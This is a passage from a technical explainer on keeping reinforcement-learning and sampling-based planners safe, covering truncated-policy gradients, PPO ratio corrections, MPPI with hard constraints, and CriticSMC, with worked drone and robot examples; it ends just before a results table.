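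With masking, the network never learns when the excluded actions are invalid, because their logits receive no gradient. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón's agents performed better without the mask than those agents did, with returns of 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest. A drone's designer should therefore not expect a policy to stay safe without the filter it trained with, even if the filter rarely seems to intervene.

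Zabounidis and colleagues reduced this dependence by also training the network to predict which actions are valid. The network then used its own predictions as a mask and reached a return of 43.2. On a robot, this mask would be a learned indicator and carry the risks of one, since a mistaken prediction could still let a forbidden action through. The experiments did not include continuous actions.

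### The score of a truncated policy

For continuous actions, the program has no excluded logits to overwrite, so it needs the truncated density itself. Inside the admissible set, this density is π/Z. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\nabla \log \pi_C(a \mid s) = \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) - \nabla \log Z(s).$$

Z is the integral of π over C(*s*). The admissible set doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the derivative can move inside the integral. Since ∇π = π∇log π,

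$$\nabla \log Z = \frac{1}{Z}\int_{C(s)} \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\,da = \int_{C(s)} \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{Z}\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,da = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\big[\nabla \log \pi\big].$$

The true score is therefore the ordinary score minus its average over the actions that the agent actually executes.

The same rule reproduces the masked gradient in Huang and Ontañón's example. The ordinary scores of the three allowed actions average (0.08, 0.08, −0.25, 0.08). Subtracting this average from the first action's ordinary score, (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), gives (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

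Suppose a policy draws one command from a standard normal distribution, only commands of −1 or below are admissible, and the agent executes −1.2. For a Gaussian, the ordinary score for the mean is (*a* − μ)/σ², which is −1.2 here. The true score subtracts the average executed command, −1.53, which gives about +0.33. If −1.2 is a good command, the ordinary score would therefore move the mean down when it should move up.

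This seems odd at first, because moving the mean up takes it further from −1.2. But it takes the mean even further from the lower commands, which compete with −1.2 for the admissible probability:

| Policy's mean | Ordinary density at −1.2 | Z | Truncated density at −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.218 | 0.184 | 1.18 |
| 0 | 0.194 | 0.159 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.171 | 0.136 | 1.26 |

In this example, the ordinary score is negative for every admissible command. The true score is positive for commands between −1.53 and −1, which make up 60% of those the agent executes, so ignoring Z gives the score the wrong sign for most of the data.

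The program can estimate the correction by drawing a few more admissible actions and averaging their ordinary scores. In *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Karunasena and colleagues (2023) face a related problem when allocating ambulances and police cars, where there are too many possible allocations to list. Their program draws a batch of allocations, discards the invalid ones and executes one of the rest. It stores the valid candidates with the executed one and uses both in a policy gradient that the paper derives for this purpose.

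### When the missing term cancels

Reversing 60% of the updates sounds disastrous, but the errors can cancel. The missing term, ∇log Z, is the same for every action in a given state. Multiplied by the advantage and averaged over the executed actions, it contributes

$$\nabla \log Z(s)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\big[A(s,a)\big].$$

If advantages are measured against the truncated policy's average, their mean is zero, and so is this contribution. A bad command at −1.8 then pushes the policy's mean up, offsetting the downward push from the good command at −1.2. The ordinary score therefore gives the right update on average.

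Updates that use the ordinary score are much noisier, however. In the example, the ordinary scores vary around −1.53 and the true ones around zero. If the advantages were pure noise, the variance of a single update would be about 13 times as large with the ordinary score as with the true one, so the agent would need about 13 times as many samples to average out the noise.

In practice the advantages are not perfectly centred either, because they depend on a network's estimate of each state's value. Suppose the network overestimates a state's value by 1, which makes every advantage 1 too low. With the true score this has no effect on average, because the true score averages zero. With the ordinary score, it adds 1.53 to the average gradient for the mean and pushes the policy away from the admissible commands. The effect grows as the policy moves, and with the mean at 1 the same error adds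 2.37. If the network underestimates the value instead, the error pushes the policy towards the admissible set. This is less harmful but still unrelated to which commands are good.

### The ratio in proximal policy optimisation

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a widely used policy gradient method that takes several update steps on the same batch of data. It keeps track of how far the policy has moved by the ratio of an action's new probability density to its old one. For a truncated policy, this ratio is

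$$\frac{\pi_{C,\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{C,\text{old}}(a \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} \cdot \frac{Z_{\text{old}}(s)}{Z_{\text{new}}(s)}.$$

If the mean moves from 0 to 0.2, the ordinary density at −1.2 falls from 0.194 to 0.150, a ratio of 0.77. But Z also falls, from 0.159 to 0.115, so the second factor is 0.159/0.115 = 1.38 and the correct ratio is 0.77 × 1.38 = 1.06. The executed command has become 6% more likely, although the ordinary ratio implies a 23% decrease.

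PPO also uses this ratio to determine when a sample should stop affecting the update. In a typical setting, this happens once the ratio has moved in the desired direction beyond the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If −1.2 was a bad command, a ratio of 0.77 implies that the policy has already reduced its probability enough, so the sample no longer affects the update, even though the agent has actually become more likely to choose that command.

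Centring the advantages does not correct the error of leaving Z_old/Z_new out of the probability ratio, where Z is the probability that a proposal passes the check. Before PPO applies its limits, the omission multiplies the correct objective in each state by Z_new/Z_old. When the new policy is better than the old one, training can then raise the objective further just by making more proposals pass the check. That may sometimes be useful, but it is a different goal from earning a high return.

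The program also has to evaluate both values of Z with the admissible set that applied when the agent acted, so it needs to store C(*s*) with each action, or enough of the state to recompute it.

### A guarantee of convergence

Projection can keep every action safe, but it generally removes any convergence guarantee the learning method had. Truncation can preserve such a guarantee. Suttle and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient algorithm with the correct score converges to the set of stationary points of the truncated policy's expected return. The gradient is zero at these points, so the result might be a local optimum rather than the best policy. Truncation also keeps every action admissible from the first step of training.

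The Safe-RPG algorithm runs the truncated policy for a random number of steps, then updates the policy using the state and action it has reached. To estimate *Q* for this pair, it continues for another random number of steps. The chance that this second run lasts at least *t* steps is γ^(*t*/2), and the algorithm multiplies the reward at step *t* by γ^(*t*/2). The reward is therefore discounted by γᵗ on average, as it should be, even though the run always ends after finitely many steps. The algorithm then draws actions uniformly from C(*s*) to estimate Z and its gradient.

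The theorem needs several conditions:

- The designer knows C(*s*) in every state, and its volume never falls below some positive minimum.
- The agent can reach every region of the safe set from every safe state.
- The policy gives some probability to every part of C(*s*) that has any volume.
- Rewards are bounded, and the ordinary score is bounded and changes smoothly with the parameters.
- The step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Their sum must be infinite, so that learning doesn't stop early, but the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out.

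The minimum volume keeps Z away from zero. The true score contains a division by Z, and without a lower limit on Z this term might change too abruptly for the proof to work. A drone flying into a gap that narrows to nothing would violate the minimum-volume condition. The bound on the score also restricts Gaussian policies. Their score is (*a* − μ)/σ², so the commands must be limited and σ must not shrink towards zero, as it often does late in training.

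The proof applies to the exact score, but the algorithm divides an estimate of Z's gradient by an estimate of Z. Like a self-normalised average, this ratio is slightly biased, so in practice the algorithm may settle near a stationary point rather than exactly at one.

### Beta policies and their tests

For their experiments, Suttle and colleagues avoid estimating Z altogether. They use the Beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters that a network can set. For each command, the agent draws *û* from a Beta distribution and converts it to

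$$a = \ell(s) + \hat u\,\big(h(s) - \ell(s)\big),$$

where ℓ and *h* are the lowest and highest admissible values in the current state. Every draw is admissible. The conversion changes the density only by the factor 1/(*h* − ℓ), which doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the score is exact without any correction.

This works only if the admissible set is a box. In the quadcopter test, the agent sets the acceleration in two horizontal directions, and the barrier function makes the safe range in one direction depend on the acceleration in the other. The program therefore solves a small optimisation problem to find the largest box that fits inside the admissible set. This also excludes some safe commands.

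The comparison method was a Gaussian policy with a filter that projected unsafe actions onto the safe set. Both this policy and the Beta policy stayed safe. The projected policy reached the goal when there was no obstacle or the obstacle was far away, but failed when the obstacle was directly between the start and the goal. The Beta policy learned to fly around it. Suttle and colleagues suspect that the projected policy kept learning the straight route, which would be best without the obstacle, while the filter kept pushing it off that route.

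In the second test, the agent had to balance a pendulum within 0.5 radians of upright. The Beta policy stayed in this range throughout training and learned faster than an ordinary Gaussian policy, which often left the range. But the Gaussian policy had no safety constraint, so its violations were to be expected. The two policies also trained with different learning rates, 0.01 and 0.0003, which makes their learning speeds hard to compare.

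These tests support restricting the policy to safe actions while it learns, but they do not test the theorem, because they used PPO instead of Safe-RPG and a rescaled Beta distribution instead of a truncated policy with an estimated Z.

### Correcting the log-probability and the entropy

In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz and colleagues derive the true score but treat Z as a constant in practice, because they could not compute its gradient for their sets. In their later work on truncated distributions, they restore the missing term. They take Z from an inner box, an outer box or a mixture of the two, because a box's Z has a formula that the program can differentiate.

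They use the same boxes for the entropy, which measures how random a policy is and equals the average of −log π. Many agents receive a bonus for entropy so that they keep exploring. For a single Gaussian command restricted to the range from *l* to *u*, the entropy is

$$H = \tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2) + \log Z - \frac{u'\varphi(u') - l'\varphi(l')}{2Z},$$

where *l*′ and *u*′ are the limits measured in standard deviations from the mean, and φ is the standard normal density. The entropy of a box is the sum over its commands.

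For a standard normal policy where only commands of −1 or below are admissible, the ordinary entropy is 1.42 and the truncated entropy is 0.34. Moving the mean to −2 leaves the ordinary entropy unchanged but raises the truncated entropy to 1.10. A bonus for truncated entropy therefore moves the policy into the admissible set, where it has more room to explore. A bonus for ordinary entropy depends only on σ, so the agent can collect it by spreading its proposals over commands it will never execute.

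Some admissible sets have gaps. With an obstacle straight ahead, a drone may steer left or right but not fly on. Stolz and colleagues cover such sets with boxes that do not overlap. If *w*ᵢ is the share of the admissible probability in box *i*, and *H*ᵢ is the entropy of the policy truncated to that box, the total entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i w_i \log w_i + \sum_i w_i H_i.$$

The preprint by Stolz and colleagues and the published version both omit the weights *w*ᵢ from the second sum, because they are mistakenly dropped near the end of the proof. The weights are necessary. For example, a command spread evenly over two separate ranges of width 0.5 has a density of 1 and an entropy of 0. Each range alone has an entropy of −0.69, so the weighted formula correctly gives 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, while the printed one gives −0.69. The error doesn't affect their learning results, since they did not train any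 agents with unions of boxes.

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, also needs the derivative of *Q* with respect to the policy's mean μ. To compute it, SAC writes each command as *a* = μ + σε, where ε is random noise, and holds ε fixed. Stolz and colleagues propose doing the same for draws that pass rejection sampling. With ε fixed, raising μ by 0.1 raises the command by 0.1. But μ also affects which values of ε pass the check. In the running example, raising μ from 0 to 0.1 raises the average executed command only from −1.53 to −1.51, so treating accepted noise as fixed exaggerates the policy's influence about fivefold. When the admissible set is a box, they can instead convert a uniform random number directly into an admissible command, which gives the correct derivative.

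### What the correction changes in training

Stolz and colleagues trained agents with PPO and SAC on three simulated tasks, with ten runs for each method. In Seeker-2D and Seeker-3D, the agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In Quadrotor, it uses two commands to hold a simplified drone steady despite disturbances. They represented the set of admissible actions as either a box, where the correction is exact, or a polytope (a shape with flat sides), where it is approximate. The uncorrected agents used the same admissible sets but took the log-probability and entropy from the ordinary policy.

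| Task | Method | Best results | Without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker-2D | PPO and SAC | Polytope with outer box | Struggled to learn with either set |
| Seeker-3D | PPO and SAC | SAC, polytope with outer box | Failed to learn with either set |
| Quadrotor | PPO | Exact box | Box failed after early progress; polytope slightly better than its corrected versions |
| Quadrotor | SAC | Exact box, and polytope with inner box | Box did not learn; polytope stopped improving early |

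The clearest evidence comes from the boxes, because the corrected and uncorrected agents differ only in whether they use the right log-probability and entropy. The corrected agents did well in Seeker-2D and were among the best in Quadrotor with both algorithms, while the uncorrected agents failed in all of these cases.

The exception is PPO with polytopes in Quadrotor, where the uncorrected agent did slightly better than all three approximations. Stolz and colleagues don't explain this result. A box may represent a slanted polytope so poorly that the approximate correction does as much harm as leaving it out. The result also fits the earlier observation that the missing term can cancel when the advantages are well centred. Naive masking also solved most of Huang and Ontañón's maps, so ignoring Z, though risky, doesn't always prevent learning.

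They give two reasons for the failures. First, the uncorrected gradient can point the wrong way, as in the example with −1.2. Second, the agent often executes actions that are very unlikely under the ordinary policy, which they say can make the gradient small. The second reason needs some qualification for a Gaussian's mean, because the score grows with the action's distance from the mean. However, PPO's ratio does change faster for such actions. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.1, the ordinary ratio at −3 falls to 0.74, already outside the usual clipping range, so PPO may stop learning from that action almost at once.

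The mixture of the two boxes gives the most accurate estimate of Z, but agents often learned better with the outer box alone, by a wide margin in Seeker-3D. Stolz and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems when the admissible set is small. The policy may then have almost no probability inside the inner box, so log Z and its gradient become extreme. The outer box overestimates Z, which keeps the updates moderate.

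The extra computation is negligible when the admissible set is already a box. For a polytope with *d* commands, finding the outer box takes 2*d* linear programs in each state, and the inner box takes one somewhat harder optimisation problem.

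## Does excluding unsafe actions one at a time give safe plans?

The methods so far check each action separately. A planner simulates whole sequences of actions before the drone executes any of them, and can discard every sequence that contains a violation. This conditions the whole path on staying admissible, so the drone generally behaves differently than it would with a filter on each action, even with the same policy and indicator.

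### Filtering each action and conditioning the path

Suppose a drone can fly over a wall or through a gap in it, and its policy chooses each route half the time. The first move on either route is admissible. Above the wall, every next command is admissible too, but in the gap only 10% of the commands the policy samples are.

With a filter on each action, the drone takes each route in 50% of flights. In the gap, it redraws until it gets an admissible command, needing ten draws on average.

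To condition, the program draws both actions without a filter and discards the pair if either is inadmissible. Out of 100 pairs, it keeps all 50 that go over the wall but only 5 of the 50 that enter the gap. The route over the wall therefore makes up 50/55, or 91%, of the remaining pairs.

A weight can turn one distribution into the other. Let $P_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the probability that the unfiltered policy, starting in state *s*, draws only admissible actions for the rest of the plan. A path of *T* admissible actions then has these probability densities:

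$$\text{filtered:}\quad \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{Z(s_t)} \qquad\qquad \text{conditioned:}\quad \frac{1}{P_{\text{safe}}(s_0)}\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Dividing the second by the first leaves the product of Z along the path, apart from a constant. A program that draws filtered paths can therefore give each one the importance weight

$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} Z(s_t).$$

The path over the wall has weight 1 and the path through the gap has weight 0.1, which normalise to 91% and 9%. If the dynamics are random, the transition probabilities appear in both densities and cancel.

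The drone can also follow the conditioned distribution one action at a time. If *s*′ is the state that action *a* leads to, the probability density of choosing *a* is

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\mathbf{1}_{C(s)}(a)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;P_{\text{safe}}(s')}{P_{\text{safe}}(s)}.$$

The truncated policy lacks the factor $P_{\text{safe}}(s')$. This factor lowers the probability of an admissible action if the original policy would probably choose an inadmissible one later.

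### When to filter and when to condition

If the filter will still be running when the drone is in the gap, both routes are equally safe. Conditioning then makes the route through the gap less likely for no good reason, because it assumes that the drone will go on drawing commands without a filter. If the planner also weights paths by *e*^(value/τ), the value of the route through the gap must be 2.3τ higher than that of the other route for the two to be equally likely, so the planner may miss a useful short cut.

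*Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) illustrates this dependence on noise with Hilbert Kappen's analogy of a spider crossing a pond. A sober spider takes the narrow bridge, but a drunk one may do better to walk around the pond. Similarly, if a less noisy policy for the drone raises Z in the gap to 0.8, the gap's share of the conditioned paths rises from 9% to 44%.

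Conditioning is the better choice if the indicator checks only for immediate violations, because such a check can let the drone fly into a dead end. If no command were admissible in the gap, the drone would still fly there half the time with a filter, but conditioning would rule the route out. Conditioning is also the right choice for predicting behaviour. For example, a traffic simulator may need to show how human drivers behave on trips without a collision, and no filter screens their actions.

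Random dynamics create a further problem. Suppose a drone is equally likely to take either of two routes. One is safe, and the other passes close to a crane, where gusts cause a collision in half of the flights. Conditioning on safety removes the flights that collide, so the crane route keeps a third of the remaining probability, and none of its surviving paths contains a harmful gust. A planner that evaluates only these paths will treat the route as perfectly safe, although the drone can't control the gusts and would still collide on half of its flights there.

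A finite penalty has a similar effect. With a penalty of 100 for a collision and a temperature of 1, the crane route's value under this kind of inference is

$$\log\big(0.5\,e^{0} + 0.5\,e^{-100}\big) \approx -0.69,$$

while its average penalty is 50. An extra reward of 1 would therefore be enough to make the crane route look better. Lioutas, Lavington and colleagues (2022), in *CRITIC SEQUENTIAL MONTE CARLO*, call this optimism bias and point out that it remains even if the planner computes the conditioned distribution exactly. The usual remedy is to restrict the distributions the planner may use, so that it can change the probabilities of actions but not those of gusts. Honda's derivation averages a plan's cost over the random outcomes before taking the exponential, which gives the crane route its full penalty of 50.

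### Averaging simulated plans

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, is a widely used way of planning with sampled paths. It applies the value-weighted target from single actions to a plan of *T* commands, with the plan's total cost *L* in place of −*Q*. At every decision, the program goes through these steps:

1. It takes the plan from the previous decision and makes *N* copies, adding different Gaussian noise to the commands in each.
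2. It simulates each copy from the drone's current state. The result is a rollout, a sequence of actions and the states they lead to. The program adds up the costs along each rollout.
3. It gives each rollout a weight that falls exponentially with its cost, and averages the noisy plans with these weights:

$$\bar w_i = \frac{e^{-L_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-L_j/\tau}}, \qquad \text{new plan} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar w_i \times \text{plan}_i.$$

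The drone executes only the first command of the new plan. The program then shifts the plan forward by one step and starts again from the new state.

Honda derives the weighted average from the fact that, among all Gaussians with a fixed width, the one with the smallest divergence from the target is centred on the target's mean. The weighted average estimates this mean, so one round of sampling is enough. The rollouts are independent, so a graphics processor can simulate thousands at the same time.

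To add a hard constraint, the designer gives every violating rollout an infinite cost, which makes its weight zero because *e*^(−∞) = 0. Suppose four rollouts have costs of 1, 2, 3 and infinity, and the temperature is 1. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 and 0. If the noise changed the first command by 0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.4, the new plan changes it by the weighted average, about 0.11. *Safe Importance Sampling in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Gandhi, Almubarak and Theodorou, 2023) justifies this rule by splitting the sampled plans into safe and unsafe ones. The unsafe plans contribute nothing to the target, so it contains only safe plans. MPPI with infinite costs thus conditions whole paths on safety, and it favors the route over the wall for the same reason as before.

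### Two ways for the average to fail

If all the rollouts violate the constraint, the weights sum to zero and there is no new plan. When each rollout has a 2% chance of being admissible and the program simulates 100, this happens in 13% of decisions. In the other decisions, the average usually depends on only two or three rollouts. A large finite penalty keeps the weights above zero, but if every rollout receives the same penalty, it cancels in the normalisation and the drone follows a violating plan as if there were no constraint.

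Averaging can also produce an unsafe plan from safe ones. Suppose a drone must pass at least 1 metre to the side of a pole. Some of the surviving rollouts pass 1.5 metres to the left and have a total weight of 0.6, while the rest pass 1.5 metres to the right and have a total weight of 0.4. The average plan passes 0.3 metres to the left, which is closer than the limit allows. An average of admissible plans is certain to be admissible only if the set of admissible plans is convex, and an obstacle usually makes it non-convex.

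As the drone approaches, random differences between rollouts normally favour one side until nearly all the weight is on that side. Honda warns that this may take too long when obstacles move or time is short. The planner can instead group similar rollouts, average within each group and execute the average of the best group. It can also choose the Gaussian that minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, from the Gaussian to the target. This tends to select one side, but needs repeated updates. With a strict indicator this divergence is infinite for every Gaussian, so the planner has to soften the constraint or replace the Gaussian, for example with a set of points.

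### Steering rollouts away from obstacles

One way to fix the first failure is to produce fewer violating rollouts. Gandhi and colleagues add a number called a barrier state to the simulation, which grows without limit as the drone approaches an obstacle. During each rollout, a feedback controller uses this number to push the simulated drone away. The program also moves the starting plan away from obstacles before adding noise. Rollouts that still collide get an infinite cost.

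An earlier test suggested that barrier-state feedback works well under noise. In *Safety in Augmented Importance Sampling*, Gandhi, Almubarak and colleagues (2022) made a simulated robot follow a path that led through an obstacle, and added strong noise to its commands. With a control barrier function filter, about 27% of the runs either became unsafe or did not reach the target in time. With a penalty method, about 60% were unsafe. With barrier-state feedback, none of the 500 runs hit the obstacle. But in discrete time, a simulated robot can jump over the barrier between two steps, so the infinite cost is still necessary.

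The 2023 tests used a simulated multirotor among 19 obstacles. The first gave it 3 seconds to reach its target. The second gave it 4 seconds and used at least ten times as much exploration noise:

| Test | Method | Flights with a collision | Flights reaching the target | Collision-free rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds, less noise | MPPI | 1.05% | 4.3% | 37.2% |
| 3 seconds, less noise | Barrier-guided MPPI | 0.84% | 68.8% | 38.5% |
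| 4 seconds, more noise | MPPI | 0.20% | 80.4% | 45% |
| 4 seconds, more noise | Barrier-guided MPPI | 3.50% | 95.2% | 58.4% |

Barrier guidance helped the multirotor reach its target, but the second test doesn't support the idea that it prevents collisions. Ordinary MPPI crashed far less often in that test, even though a smaller share of its rollouts was safe. In the first test, the share of safe rollouts was almost the same for both methods, so it can't explain the large difference in success. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a better starting plan mattered more. The guided method took 4 to 6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 3 to 4 for ordinary MPPI.

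Changing the rollouts can also bias the importance weights, as Honda notes for methods that project rollouts onto the feasible set.

### Weighting plans by their chance of being safe

Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues (2025), in *BC-MPPI*, replace the indicator with a probability. A neural network predicts by how much a plan will violate each constraint, and how uncertain that prediction is. If the predicted violation is μ, with negative values meaning safe, and its standard deviation is σ, the probability of satisfying the constraint is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve up to that point. The weight becomes

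$$w_i = e^{-L_i/\tau}\,\prod_{j}\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}}\right),$$

with one factor for each constraint *j*.

A plan with μ = −0.2 and σ = 0.1 keeps 98% of its weight, and one with μ = 0.1 and the same σ keeps 16%. Greater uncertainty moves this fraction towards one half. If σ is 1 instead of 0.1, the plan with a predicted violation of 0.1 keeps 46% of its weight, so a predicted violation reduces a plan's weight less when the network is unsure.

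The program still has a plan when every rollout looks dangerous, because the weights don't all become zero. But the constraint is no longer hard. A plan with a 1% chance of being safe has as much weight as a certainly safe plan if its cost is lower by 4.6τ. If every plan has a 1% chance of being safe, the factor cancels and the drone acts as if all were safe. A designer would need to monitor the probabilities before normalising them. Ezeji and colleagues propose such a check, which would hand control to a simpler, verified controller when the value falls too low.

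BC-MPPI's network was trained on 1,000 simulated rollouts, and the method was tested on a simulated quadrotor with 3 to 15 obstacles. A version of MPPI that only penalized violations never reached the target. Ordinary MPPI, which rejected unsafe rollouts, did better. BC-MPPI had fewer collisions than ordinary MPPI in the most complex scenarios and stayed slightly closer to the target, but it ran more slowly. When the obstacles moved, the two methods kept about the same average distance from them.

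These results are unlikely to come from accurate risk estimates. On rollouts it had not trained on, the network explained only about 8% of the variation in violations. Its inputs were 100 numbers for the commands and 13 for the initial state. Thirteen numbers are just enough for a quadrotor's own position, orientation and velocities, so the network probably had no information about where the obstacles were.

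### Keeping a way out

*SCRAMPPI* (Srirangam, Jung and colleagues, 2026) deals with both failures of MPPI and keeps the strict indicator. It requires that the robot can still reach a safe place within a fixed time from every state along a plan. A grid computed in advance shows which states allow this. The program looks up every simulated state in the grid, which is much faster than searching for an escape route from each one.

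When a rollout fails the check, the program replaces the rollout's past with that of a randomly chosen survivor but keeps its remaining commands. One survivor can supply the beginning of many new plans. The program starts with several groups of rollouts, each following a different route around the obstacles, and copies only within a group. Otherwise the survivors on an easy route would soon replace all the rollouts on a difficult one. The program then simulates every resulting plan again from the start and gives zero weight to any that still violates a constraint.

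Averaging may still produce an unsafe plan, so the program checks the first command of the averaged plan. If that command fails, the program checks the first command of the lowest-cost surviving plan. If this also fails, or if no rollout survives, the program reports a failure, which the designer can use to trigger the escape manoeuvre. Checking one command is enough in principle, because a state that passes the check has an escape route.

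Srirangam and colleagues simulated 100 cluttered maps, where a robot discovered the obstacles as it moved, and 25 versions of a road bend with hidden patches of ice. They compared standard MPPI with three methods that plan for an escape. One uses a second MPPI search to look for an escape from each state, and another optimises the main plan and the escape together:

| Result | MPPI | Nested search | Joint optimisation | SCRAMPPI |
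|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps: runs reaching the goal | 88% | 97% | 84% | 100% |
| Maps: states without an escape, per run | 15.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ice: runs completed | 12% | 80% | 72% | 100% |
| Ice: states without an escape, per run | 18.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0 |

The success rates are stronger evidence than the counts of states without an escape, because those counts used the same kind of grid that SCRAMPPI uses for planning, which makes its zeros close to guaranteed. Both tests assumed that no outside disturbance acts on the robot. A real wheeled robot reached the goal in all 20 ordinary trials, and in 20 others it reached a hiding place within 1.6 seconds of an operator's signal.

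Planning took about 50 milliseconds per decision on the maps, compared with 165 for the nested search. But the grid limits the method to simple models. Computing the grid took 0.055 seconds for the map robot, which has three state variables, and 9.7 seconds for the car, which has five.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Every rollout depends on the simulator. If the real motors respond more slowly than the simulated ones, a plan that clears an obstacle in simulation may hit it in flight. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, therefore make the controller more cautious when its predictions are wrong. After each command, the program compares the predicted state with the measured one and keeps a running average of the error. As this average grows, four settings change:

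- The safety margin around obstacles grows.
- The penalty for entering the margin increases.
- The noise in the sampled plans shrinks.
- The temperature rises, so the weights become more even.

The higher temperature gives worse plans more weight, but it also limits the damage when a model error makes a plan's cost look too low. Yoon and Kim prove that the effect of cost errors on the weights is at most proportional to the size of the errors divided by the temperature. More even weights could make it more likely that the planner averages plans that pass on opposite sides of an obstacle, although the smaller noise counteracts this by keeping the rollouts together.

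The experiments consisted of 50 simulated trials on each of two systems. For a point-shaped robot with slow motors, the success rate rose from 64% with standard MPPI to 94%, and the average number of steps in violation fell from 4.2 to 0.6. For a robot arm with two joints, success rose from 56% to 96%, and violations fell from 3.1 steps to 0.1. The point robot took about 7% longer to reach its goal, but the arm reached its goal much faster. The comparison did not include standard MPPI with a larger fixed margin, which might have achieved some of the improvement. Some violations remain because the constraint is a soft penalty.

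*DM-MPPI* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the penalty according to the share of rollouts that violate a constraint. This can make the controller more cautious near obstacles, but it can't detect errors in the model, because the model itself generates the rollouts.

### Replacing failed paths as they fail

MPPI simulates a rollout to the end even if it collides at the second step. Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, checks the paths after every step and replaces those that have failed. It keeps *N* simulated copies of the drone, called particles, and repeats four steps:

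1. Draw an action for each particle from the policy.
2. Simulate the next state.
3. Weight each particle by *e*^*r*, where *r* is 0 if the new state satisfies the constraints and a large negative number otherwise.
4. Draw *N* particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.

In the example with the wall, 100 particles split into about 50 over the wall and 50 in the gap. After the next action, all of those over the wall survive, but only about 5 of those in the gap do. The program draws 100 new particles from these 55, so about 91 are copies from the route over the wall and 9 from the gap. These are the proportions of the conditioned distribution, and the program gets them without computing Z. Each particle also keeps a single path, so the drone can follow one of them instead of averaging paths that pass on the left with paths that pass on the right.

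This procedure can fail because it removes particles only after a violation. If all the simulated cars are driving fast towards a wall, they have equal weights until it is too late to brake, and then they all crash. Lioutas and colleagues point out that the program may wrongly treat the collision as inevitable because no particle braked early enough.

### Using a critic to look ahead

CriticSMC, the method of Lioutas and colleagues, adds a warning of later violations. A neural network, the critic, estimates

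$$Q(s,a) = r + \log \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[e^{Q(s',a')}\big],$$

where *r* is 0 or a large penalty, *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the next action. If the penalty is large enough, *e*^*Q* is practically the probability that the policy will avoid all violations after taking action *a*. It is the factor $P_{\text{safe}}(s')$ from the conditioned policy, multiplied by the indicator. An action that leads over the wall has *Q* = 0, and one that leads into the gap has *Q* = log 0.1 ≈ −2.3.

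The critic needs only the current state and the action, so the program can use it before simulating anything. This makes it cheap to try many actions:

1. For each of the *N* particles, draw *K* candidate actions from the policy.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by *e*^*Q* for each candidate.
3. Draw *N* of the *N* × *K* candidates in proportion to these weights.
4. Simulate the next state for the chosen candidates only.
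5. Multiply each weight by *e*^(*r* − *Q*), which removes the critic's estimate and adds the actual result of the step.

The last step avoids counting the same risk twice. In the example, the critic reduces the gap's share to 9 particles out of 100 at the first action. Dividing by *e*^*Q* then gives each of those 9 a weight of 10, compared with 1 for each of the other 91. At the second action, only a tenth of the gap's candidates are admissible, so its total weight falls from 90 to 9 and the final proportions are again 91 to 9. Without the correction, the gap's total weight would fall from 9 to 0.9, leaving it a share of only 1%.

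An inaccurate critic therefore doesn't change the final distribution when there are enough particles, but it can when there are few, because the program may never try a good action to which the critic gives a very low value.

With one particle, the procedure is the sampling-importance-resampling used earlier for single actions, with *e*^*Q* as the weight. The procedure needs no simulator once the critic is trained, so a car can use it to choose each command as it drives.

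### How well CriticSMC avoided collisions

The first test was a simple simulation in which an agent has to reach a goal behind a barrier while other agents chase it. The policy, called the prior, moves towards the goal at random and has no information about the barrier or the pursuers. A run counts as an infraction if the agent hits a wall or another agent, or leaves the area. Lioutas and colleagues ran each method six times from each of 500 starting situations:

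| Method | Infraction rate |
|---|---|
| Prior policy | 0.84 |
| Rejection sampling, up to 1,000 trials | 0.78 |
| Earlier sequential Monte Carlo method, 50 particles | 0.14 |
| CriticSMC, 50 particles and 1,024 candidates | 0.02 |

If each trial is a complete path, rejection sampling's poor result implies that the prior's successes are concentrated in a few easy situations. If the prior succeeded 16% of the time from every starting situation, a thousand trials would almost never all fail. In most of the other situations, its chance of success must be below one in a thousand. The earlier method also uses learned values to look ahead, but it has to simulate the next state before it can weight an action, so trying many candidates takes a lot of compute.

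A separate run in the same environment shows how much each part of CriticSMC contributes, though its rates are not directly comparable with those in the table. With 50 particles, standard sequential Monte Carlo had an infraction rate of 0.183. Drawing 1,024 candidates without the critic reduced it to 0.119, and using the critic with one candidate per particle reduced it to 0.072. Using both the critic and 1,024 candidates reduced it to 0.008. With a single particle, using both reduced the rate from 0.774 to 0.094.

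The second test used recorded traffic at four locations. The prior was an existing model of human driving, and the aim was to reduce collisions while keeping the driving humanlike. Each run predicted three seconds of driving from one second of observation. CriticSMC used 5 particles with 128 candidates each, the earlier method used 5 particles, and rejection sampling had up to five trials. The last column gives the results with one particle, where the car had to choose each command without simulating what would follow:

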